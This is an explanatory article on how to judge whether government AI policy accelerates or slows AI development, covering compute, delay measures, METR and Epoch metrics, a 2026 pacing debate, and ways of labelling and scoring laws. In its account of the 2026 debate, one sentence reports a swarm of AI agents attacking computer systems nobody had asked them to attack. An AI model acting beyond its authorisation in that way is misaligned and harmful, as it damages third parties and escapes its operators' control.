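# How to judge whether a government policy accelerates or slows AI development

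## Background: how AI advances and how governments affect it

Governments influence how fast artificial intelligence (AI) improves by paying for research, approving data centres, buying AI software for their own offices and setting rules for the companies that build it. Many policies do several of these things at once, so people disagree about whether a policy as a whole speeds up or slows down AI development.

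A hypothetical law, the AI Growth and Testing Act, shows how the disagreement starts. Under the first part, the government refunds small businesses a fifth of what they spend on AI services. The second part requires any company that builds a frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time) to test it for dangerous abilities for 60 days before releasing it.

An investor says the Act will speed up AI development because more businesses will buy AI, and developers will spend the extra revenue on chips and researchers for the next model. A lawyer at one of those developers says the Act will slow it down because staff who could be improving the next model will be running tests, and a product will start earning money in May instead of March.

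Both have described a real mechanism. But the investor has not asked how many of those businesses would have bought AI without the refund. The lawyer has not asked whether the company's engineers wait for the tests to finish or start on the next model the day after training ends. Neither has estimated a delay, meaning how much later (or sooner) a given capability arrives because of the Act, so they cannot compare the two effects.

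### The inputs to AI development

AI development here means the creation of more capable AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, traces progress at the frontier to three inputs. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI models. Algorithmic progress means methods that get more capability from the same compute. Data are the text, images and other examples a model learns from. Each year in the period up to 2025, compute for the largest training runs multiplied by about 5, the efficiency of methods by 2 to 6, and the size of training datasets by about 2.5.

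All of this depends on people, money and energy. Researchers devise the methods, and large numbers of data workers label and clean the examples. A frontier training run in 2025 cost roughly $500 million in compute alone, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. The chips also need electricity. Analyses that the same experts reviewed found that compute per model could keep growing at its recent rate until about 2030 before power or chip manufacturing set a hard limit. They differed on what would happen after that.

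Adding more of an input does little to speed up AI development unless a shortage of that input is currently limiting progress. Such an input is called the binding constraint. For example, if finished data centres are idle because they have no grid connection, quicker permits for power lines will let developers finish the next model sooner, while a grant for more AI doctorates will do almost nothing. If developers lack chips instead, the power lines will not help either.

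Compute is the hardest input to reason about, because developers use it in several ways. They train models with it and run experiments with it. Increasingly they also run copies of existing models that do research work themselves, and this is the use that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets apart from the other two. A formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts it compactly:

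$$N = KC^{\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of effective AI researchers, $K$ is the compute that runs them, and $C^{\gamma}$ adjusts for how capable each one is. Doubling the compute doubles $N$, and a better model increases $N$ on the same chips. Under this formula, a policy that restricts chips also restricts skilled labour.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he has both an inside view and a commercial stake.

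Compute that goes to one use is not available for another. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and the shares add up to one. The pace of capability is then

$$\text{pace} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $K$ is now all installed compute, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly research responds to extra compute. The term $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research when the best models have capability $F$; it rises with $F$, because better models help with the research. The calibration sets $\varepsilon$ at one half, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The same arithmetic works in reverse. A policy that halved research compute would leave about 71% of the pace, since the square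 root of one half is 0.71. But one half is an assumption, and a good deal hangs on it: with $\varepsilon$ at one, halving the compute would halve the pace.

The fixed budget also matters for the invented Act. If subsidised businesses start using more AI before developers can install more chips, developers will have to meet the extra demand with chips they would otherwise use for one kind of research or the other. The refund could therefore slow development for a while.

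Algorithmic progress itself seems to depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most leading models now use. The other was a better way of dividing a compute budget between model size and the amount of data. Both changes save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so much of the measured progress in methods might not have appeared if compute had stayed flat. An analyst who assumes that methods will keep improving at the old rate under a compute cap will probably underestimate the slowdown.

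The 88% figure is an extrapolation that is sensitive to how the LSTM's performance scales, and it covers progress only up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025 more of the gains were coming from refinements after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The 88% figure does not show whether those gains depend on scale in the same way.

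### Development, release and adoption

People use "AI progress" to mean development, release or adoption, which can move at quite different speeds. Development produces a more capable system. Release makes a model available to people outside the company that built it. Adoption is the use of existing AI systems by people, firms and public bodies.

To build an AI model, engineers first collect and clean data. Pre-training, the main training run, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, engineers refine the model with selected examples and feedback on its answers. They then build it into a product with a chat window, filters and other software before releasing it to customers.

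A company can use its own model before releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes external deployment from internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within the company, and notes that outsiders know little about internal deployment. An unreleased model can write code and run experiments to help develop its successor. A government that blocks a model's release therefore cuts off the company's income from that model, but the company can still use it to develop the next one.

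Adoption can also grow without better models. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, hospitals and accountants would keep finding uses for the models they already had. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", spreads advanced abilities cheaply to developers with few resources. But it needs a teacher to copy, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. A policy that encouraged distillation might put many capable models on the market without improving the best one.

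These categories sometimes overlap. Many current systems give better answers when they use more compute on a question, so a model can become more capable in practice after its release without any new training.

Even so, the invented Act's refund acts on adoption, and its testing duty acts on release. Neither acts directly on development, which is what the investor and the lawyer were arguing about. They can affect development only through something else, such as revenue, staff time or the supply of chips.

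### The tools governments have

The table lists the main policy tools with the input or stage that each one touches first.

| Tool | What the government does | What it touches first |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Pays part of the cost of research, chips or AI use | Money for developers, or adoption if users get the payment |
| Procurement | Buys AI systems for public bodies | Adoption |
| Permits | Approves data centres, power plants and grid connections | Energy and compute |
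| Testing duties | Makes developers test models before release | Release |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity without official approval | Development or release, depending on which needs the licence |
| Liability | Makes developers pay for harm that their systems cause | Release, and money |
| Export controls | Restricts sales of chips or other technology abroad | Compute in the countries that cannot buy |
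| Waiting periods | Requires a gap between training a frontier model and using it to build better ones | Development |

The last column is only a starting point for analysis. A testing requirement affects release first, but it could also slow development if developers have to move their best engineers onto the tests. Export controls raise a different difficulty because they are meant to slow development in one country but not in another. Amodei wants speed limits on AI development at home, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that he also supports as ways to slow or restrain China. Whether these policies together slow AI development depends partly on which country's development one measures.

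Policies usually combine several tools. One example is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023 and is no longer in force. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, summarizes it in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The summary describes measures to improve American innovation and leadership in AI, along with protections for privacy and against discrimination. The order also called for the federal government to use more AI, and it applied mainly to government bodies, not private companies.

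Recent proposals are just as mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a managed pace for frontier development overall. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei adds that the new rules should not weaken existing liability law, so a company that followed them all could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

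### The debate over pace in 2026

People who want AI to advance quickly argue that it could cure diseases and raise living standards, so delay would lead to preventable deaths, and that a country which slows down may lose its lead to a rival. Others want to slow down because they think capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them and safety researchers need time to catch up. Some people accept much of both arguments. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

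In 2026 this became a dispute about government policy. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. It cited the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The plan did not include a halt to training. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the same day that they agreed with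 Amodei's concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also counted leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

The Trump administration refused. President Donald Trump told reporters on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. NPR also reported a different argument from David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who said that companies that found their own models frightening were free to slow down and should stop pretending that they needed permission. That reply does not address the signatories' point about competition, though Sacks also observed that the companies had a selfish reason to be cautious, because a damaging cyberattack by their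 products could expose them to enormous legal claims.

Kitson (2026) reported in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* that Trump had dinner with Amodei later in the month and still opposed a slowdown afterwards. Instead, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the signatories are to apply four layers of checks to their own work, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board, and the text leaves room for future laws.

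Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults held this view in late September, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought development was too slow. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gathered five national polls from 2026, in each of which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

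Some of that spread probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac University, which got the 77%, offered the options of stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News and YouGov attached no such condition and got 55%, with 37% content with the current pace. In January, Fox News asked whether the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, and 59% said yes. That question is about adoption, so someone could say yes and still want better models as soon as possible.

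## What counts as faster or slower

Confusing development with adoption is only one way people misunderstand each other about speed. The claim "This policy accelerates AI" is incomplete until the speaker specifies what is advancing, where, by what date and by how much.

Faster AI development could mean faster improvement in the most capable model anywhere or in one country's best model, or faster growth in the number of AI firms or the share of businesses that use AI. If a government funds a hundred new companies that all build products on the same existing model, the country gains a hundred AI firms, but the best model does not improve.

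Even claims about the pace of frontier models can refer to either the whole frontier or one company's models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models of the older kind gained only 6 points a year. In a November 2026 addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split this trend by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Both companies are American, so the frontier trend would have supported a claim that a 2024 US law sped up AI, but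 Anthropic's trend would not.

The place matters most for policies like export controls, which target one country's development. The date matters because a policy's effect can change direction. For example, the refund in the hypothetical AI Growth and Testing Act might slow research while chips are scarce and speed it up once the extra revenue has paid for more chips.

A policy that brings a new model forward by three days technically accelerates AI, but few people would bother to argue about so small a change. Anthropic's safety policy sets a much higher bar, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company will consider its progress "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own work, rather than extra compute, is a plausible cause.

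A complete claim about the invented Act might therefore be: "The Act will delay by about two months any capability that the world's best model would otherwise have gained by the end of 2028." That may turn out to be false, but it is specific enough for people to disagree about.

### Measuring the effect as a delay

For a given capability $c$, the delay is

$$D(c) = T_{\text{policy}}(c) - T_{\text{baseline}}(c)$$

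where $T_{\text{policy}}(c)$ is the date the capability arrives with the policy and $T_{\text{baseline}}(c)$ is the date it arrives in the baseline, the course of events without the policy that the analyst has chosen for comparison. If a model that can run a small company arrives in September 2030 with the policy and would have arrived in June without it, the delay is three months. If it arrives in March, the delay is minus three months. Nobody can observe both dates, so at least one of them is always an estimate.

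Time is a better unit than points on a test because AI capability has no natural scale. Going from 80% to 90% on an exam may take far more ability than going from 40% to 50%, so "progress slowed by a fifth" can be true on one scale and false on another. Measuring a delay requires only the dates on which models reach a given level, and stretching the scale doesn't change those dates. The measure still has to rank models correctly.

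### A one-time shift and a change in slope

Two policies can cause the same delay now and very different delays later. Suppose one government halts all frontier development for six months, after which progress resumes at its old rate with no catching up. Another government imposes rules that make capability grow 10% more slowly from then on. The table shows how each policy affects three capabilities that would otherwise have arrived 2, 5 and 10 years from now.

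| Arrival in the baseline | Arrival with the halt | Delay from the halt | Arrival with slower growth | Delay from slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months | 2.2 years | 2.7 months |
| 5 years | 5.5 years | 6 months | 5.6 years | 6.7 months |
| 10 years | 10.5 years | 6 months | 11.1 years | 13.3 months |

The halt delays every capability by six months. With growth at nine tenths of the old rate, any capability takes $1/0.9$ times as long to reach, or about 11% longer, so the delay is longer for capabilities that were further away. The two policies cause the same delay for capabilities that were four and a half years away. Someone who wanted as little delay as possible and looked only two years ahead would choose slower growth, but it would delay capabilities that were ten years away by more than twice as much as the halt.

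A one-time shift is hard to distinguish from a change in slope in real data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays its central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and this also fitted quite well. The choice matters for forecasts because the jump would not happen again. A year at twice the old slope brings as much progress as 24 months at the old pace, compared with about 20 months for a year at 1.63 times.

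### Measures of progress and what they leave out

**Training compute** is relatively easy to count, but it leaves out algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. The disclosure surprised many people, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap on training runs at $10^{26}$ operations would not have affected most of those models, and an analyst who tracked only the largest runs would have missed that.

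**METR's time horizon** measures what models can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

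METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The long-run figure METR (2026) gave in January was about six and a half months per doubling. So a delay of a given length now reduces capability more. At the older rate, after a six-month delay, the best model could finish tasks only a little over half as long as it could have without the delay. At the current rate, the tasks would be less than a third as long.

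The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. METR's older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. Ordinary work also seems much harder for AI than these tasks. Faisal cites calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on company data. At an 80% success rate, horizons on real work were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

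The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which equals about four months of progress at the current rate. The error would mostly cancel out in a comparison of two models tested on the same tasks, but it could badly distort an estimate of when AI will reach a given horizon.

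Some doublings of an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, take a larger gain in ability than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law that took effect while models were going from 3 minutes to 30 might have been credited with a speed-up it did not cause.

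**Benchmark scores** have a ceiling. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which a much better model can hardly score higher than its predecessor. If a law took effect then, progress would seem to have stopped. Epoch AI's index avoids this by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but how much improvement a point represents then depends on the statistical model that links them. The underlying scores can also overstate ability because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

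The apparent date of a change can also depend on the measure. In the index, Epoch AI dates the 2024 speed-up to April and puts it at 90%. In METR's time horizon, the speed-up comes in October and is 40%. A law passed in July 2024 would have come after the April speed-up but before the October one, so whether it could have been the cause would depend on the measure used.

**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool, but he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results to teach it to write code or solve science problems. The Japanese news site oaoage gives Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Three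 successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but a worse index score (137 against 149).

That became a practical problem in November 2026, when OpenAI published its loss figures and its chief scientist proposed that companies use such measures to set limits on themselves. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that this was mostly a one-time shift, in which OpenAI fixed a two-year failure to scale up pre-training and collected two years of research gains at once. Two capability indices show no matching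 break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, that models differ in how well they use additional output to improve their results. Whether AI development sped up in early 2026 therefore depends on the measure used.

**Release dates** are public and exact, but they depend on business decisions. In December, Anthropic published figures that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the best model customers could buy.

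**Patents, investment and startup counts** are easy to compare between countries but are poor measures of progress at the frontier. Patent data lags because offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and METR's time horizon doubles five times in that period at the current rate. Companies that keep their methods secret may file nothing. Investment is an input, and it can rise because chips have become more expensive or because developers need more data centres to serve customers. A startup count gives a frontier developer the same weight as a three-person chatbot startup.

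More direct evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how each company allocates compute. The compute figures would especially help with mixed policies, because they could show whether extra customer demand was taking chips away from research.

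### Cases where the answer depends on the definition

Consider a policy that slows one country but not the world. The world first has a capability when the fastest country gets there:

$$T_{\text{world}}(c) = \min_i T_i(c)$$

Here $T_i(c)$ is the date country $i$ reaches the capability, and $\min$ gives the earliest of those dates. Suppose Country A would reach it in June 2028 and Country B in December 2028. If a new law delays A by four months, the world gets the capability four months later. If the law delays A by ten months, B reaches it first, and the world gets it only six months later. An export control that delays B by ten months does not change the date the world gets it.

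A critic who says A's law delays AI by ten months (nationally) and a supporter who says six (globally) can both be right. The national figure matters to a minister worried about losing a lead, and the global figure to someone who wants more time before a dangerous capability exists anywhere. The example assumes B's date is fixed, but real rivals copy the leader and respond to its laws.

The invented Act's testing duty could delay public release without delaying internal progress. If engineers start on the next model while colleagues run the tests, customers get each model 60 days late, but the company has the capability as early as it would have without the Act. The delay is 60 days if $T$ refers to when the model is publicly available and zero if it refers to when the model first exists. An analyst who had only release dates would report that AI development had slowed.

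Unreleased models can also hide a speed-up. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress stepped up once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. With the internal models included, the estimate is about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Few outsiders can check such a figure. METR had unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

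Progress can also be confined to one field. Suppose a government lets companies train diagnostic models on hospital records, and a system that reads scans as well as a specialist arrives a year earlier than it otherwise would have. The policy has accelerated medical AI by a year. The best general model may be no better, and METR's time horizon would not change, since it is measured mostly on software tasks. General models could improve slightly more slowly if developers moved researchers and chips to medicine. A fair assessment reports the two results separately, because the year gained in radiology doesn't show whether general models advanced faster or slower.

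### When "no detectable effect" is the right verdict

Many policies probably change the pace of AI development by too little to measure. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6 on its index, with a 90% confidence interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That interval is 5 points wide, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. If the testing duty delayed development by its full 60 days, the best model would score about 2.3 points lower than otherwise, a difference too small to detect from one model's score. Scores from more models would help, but frontier models come out months apart, and many things besides the law change in that time.

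"No detectable effect" is the right verdict when the estimated delay, with its margin of error, includes zero. The analyst should also report the margin. An estimated delay of one month, give or take two months, is compatible with no effect and rules out a delay of half a year. If the margin were two years instead, the estimate would rule out almost nothing, and "unknown" would be a better verdict.

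The verdict also has to specify the date at which the effect is measured. In the earlier example of a 10% cut in growth, the delay after two years is under three months, and an evaluation at that point would probably find no effect. The same policy adds more than a year to the wait for capabilities that were ten years away.

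## Judging a policy by its aims and wording

When a delay is too small to measure, or a policy is too new, the easiest alternative is to classify the policy by reading its text. A law that funds supercomputers seems to speed up AI development, while a law that bans some uses of AI seems to slow it. People can make this judgment on the day a bill comes out because they don't have to estimate when any capability will arrive.

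A careful reader can learn a policy's aim and provisions from its text. The aim is the result its drafters want, and the provisions are the specific things it requires, forbids or pays for. The policy's effect is what changes compared with the baseline, which the text alone can't establish. The title of the invented AI Growth and Testing Act suggests that it aims for both growth and safer models. Its provisions are the refund and the testing duty. Its effect on development is the delay, which the investor and the lawyer could not determine by rereading the Act.

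### Expansive and restrictive laws

Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) labelled laws in this way for the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. They searched the legislation of 128 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 148 laws passed between 2016 and 2023. They set aside those that mentioned AI only in passing. Two people labelled each remaining law, and a third settled any disagreement.

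An "expansive" law aims to improve a nation's AI capabilities, for example by setting up a network of publicly accessible supercomputers. A "restrictive" law limits the use of AI, for example with rules on facial recognition. A law could get both labels or neither. In 2023, the 20 laws relevant enough to label received 21 labels in total, so at least one got both.

| Year | Expansive | Restrictive | Restrictive share of labels |
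|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2018 | 7 | 1 | 13% |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| 2020 | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| 2021 | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| 2022 | 17 | 7 | 29% |
| 2023 | 13 | 8 | 38% |

These counts come from Stanford HAI's chart, and the restrictive figures for 2017 to 2019 follow from its yearly totals. The table leaves out 2016, for which the chart has only one label.

Stanford HAI concluded that legislators were shifting toward restriction. The counts support that over the whole period, although expansive labels were more common than restrictive ones in every year. The rise in the restrictive share from 29% to 38% in 2023 is weaker evidence, because it happened mainly because there were four fewer expansive laws. The number of restrictive laws rose by only one.

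The coding seems to have stopped there. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still count AI laws, but neither policy chapter lists a breakdown by approach. The series therefore ends before 2025, when US federal policy shifted toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

Under these definitions, the invented Act would probably be both "expansive" for its refund and "restrictive" for its testing duty. Both labels would be accurate, but they wouldn't help the investor and the lawyer decide whether the Act accelerates or slows AI development.

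### Two instruments that give scores

Two groups of researchers proposed more detailed methods in 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores a country's whole "portfolio" of AI policy, including its laws, strategies, budgets and official guidance, as it stood on a stated date. The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social benefit. Scorers divide each criterion into narrower questions and score each from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision). On legal force, for example, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would get a 2.

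Support for research and development is one of these narrower questions. Each category makes up a fifth of the total, innovation is a fifth of its category, and research support is a third of innovation. Research support therefore accounts for

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the overall score. A government that went from no support at all to comprehensive support, a rise of four points on that question, would add only about 0.05 to its total.

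Restrictions don't reduce the score, and strict safety standards raise it in a different category. A country that funds research generously and regulates tightly will therefore outscore one that does neither. A high total means a country's policies are thorough as written, but those policies could either speed up or slow down development. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues recommend starting with the category results.

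One of their questions, whether regulation is friendly to innovation, mixes a policy's wording with its effect. The lowest score is for a framework that is rigid, "hindering innovation". A scorer can identify rigid rules by reading the text, but whether those rules hinder innovation depends on what developers do.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses software to score single documents from 0 to 100 on each of five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The software cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words and measures how close each passage is in meaning to 31 short descriptions, such as "workforce development" or "export controls". It keeps the best match for each description, and the score for a subject is a weighted average of these matches. The EU's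 AI Act scores 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security.

Research, investment and incentives together make up 20% of the industrial policy score. But the software detects only whether a document discusses a topic. Carvão and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish provisions that promote something from provisions that restrict it. A bill to subsidise data centres and a bill to ban them could get similar scores for compute capacity.

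### What labels and scores are good for

Labelling policies takes little work. A small team at Stanford covered 128 countries, and Carvão and colleagues ran their software on 883 documents from the AGORA archive. Estimating a delay for even one of those documents would take far more work, so an analyst with hundreds of bills to consider could sensibly use labels to decide which ones to study.

Other people can also repeat the work and check it. Stanford HAI published its definitions, and Prabhakar and colleagues ask scorers to cite the provision behind every score and to calculate how often they agree before discussing their differences. Different scorers may still get very different results. Carvão and colleagues gave the same scoring guide to several commercial language models and compared the results with their own software's. Their software gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition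 law for large online platforms, 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Grok 4.1 gave it 100 and 0.

The labels are most informative about what legislators want. Laws labeled restrictive rose from one of nine in 2019 to eight of 21 in 2023, which is decent evidence that lawmakers had become more worried about AI, whether or not any of the laws worked.

### From wording to effect

The labels do not show a policy's effects. Stanford HAI also labelled the regulations that government agencies issued in 2023. It counted 3 expansive labels and 10 restrictive ones in the United States, and 12 expansive and 8 restrictive in the European Union. Treating these labels as effects would imply that American agencies were slowing AI down while the EU was speeding it up, the opposite of their reputations. Some of the American rules may not have been aimed at American developers. The bureau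 that administers US export controls issued four of that year's 25 AI-related regulations.

Anyone who infers a policy's effect on AI development from its wording has to assume that:

1. the policy achieves its aim;
2. the government funds and enforces the provisions;
3. the provisions all matter equally;
4. a limit on the use of AI is also a limit on its development.

**A policy may not last long enough to achieve its aim.** In March 2024, India told technology firms to get government approval before launching new AI models. Stanford HAI reports that entrepreneurs and investors objected, and that less than a month later the government replaced the requirement with guidelines for self-regulation. The original advisory was restrictive in its aim, but it would have been wrong to expect a lasting effect.

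An analyst could avoid this mistake by labelling only laws in force. Stanford HAI excluded repealed laws and bills that never passed, which matters a great deal in the United States, where Congress passed one of the 181 AI bills proposed in 2023. But a policy in force can still provoke a response that works against it. In May 2024, amid tightening US export controls, China launched a $47.5 billion fund to boost its own chip production. The controls may still have slowed China's AI development, but no one could have predicted from their text how much of the slowdown the fund would undo.

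**Governments don't always pay for or enforce what they announce.** In 2023 the British government promised £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for a programme that funds computing power for AI research. Both were clearly expansive measures, close to the example in Stanford HAI's definition. A new government cancelled both in August 2024 and said its predecessor had not properly funded them.

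Restrictive provisions can fail in a similar way. A federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes two weeks after the governor signed it. Prabhakar and colleagues score whether a policy comes with a budget and penalties, but they acknowledge that a carefully drafted law can score well even if officials barely enforce it. Experts interviewed by Carvão and colleagues raised the same problem, and one wanted every scoring guide to include a line about enforcement.

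**Provisions differ greatly in size.** The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided more than $50 billion for the American semiconductor industry, counts as one law in Stanford HAI's data. So does the AI Training Act of the same year, which requires AI training for federal employees. Stanford HAI warns that its method may undercount large acts that contain several AI measures. Counting each measure separately would help a little, but it would still give a chip factory the same weight as a training course.

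Fixed weights don't solve this. Research support makes up 1.3% of the score in one instrument and a fifth of the industrial policy score in the other, whether the government spends a million dollars or ten billion. Prabhakar and colleagues describe their equal weights as a transparent starting point and don't claim that every question is equally important. To weight provisions by their effect on development, an analyst would already need to know those effects.

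**A policy can limit the use of AI without limiting its development.** China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to use lawful training data, deal with prohibited content and, for some services, undergo a security assessment. These rules are restrictive, but they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, do not cover internal research and use. A Chinese company could therefore keep developing better models in-house without being subject to them.

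Stanford HAI's definitions make it easy to miss the difference between limiting the use of AI and slowing its development. A law is "restrictive" if it limits how people use AI, while an agency regulation is "restrictive" if it curtails AI capabilities. The example in both cases is a restriction on facial recognition, but banning the police from using it does not make any model less capable. The "expansive" label is similarly ambiguous, since a nation can enhance its AI capabilities by building better systems or by teaching more people to use the ones it has.

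More precise labels help, but they can still mislead. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) compares AI rules from five jurisdictions on eleven measures, one of which separates rules about a technology from rules about its applications. It classes China's approach as focused on technology because the rules cover generative AI in general rather than a particular use such as healthcare. The label describes the rules' subject reasonably well, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the rules restrict research.

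Defenders of coding can accept all of these counterexamples, because the designers of the labels and scores never meant them to measure effects. Stanford HAI presented its labels as a guide to legislators' priorities, and its 2026 edition warns that data on national AI strategies show "policy intent rather than actual progress". Prabhakar and colleagues say that their score does not infer outcomes from a policy's wording. Carvão and colleagues measure what a document is about and leave users to judge its effects.

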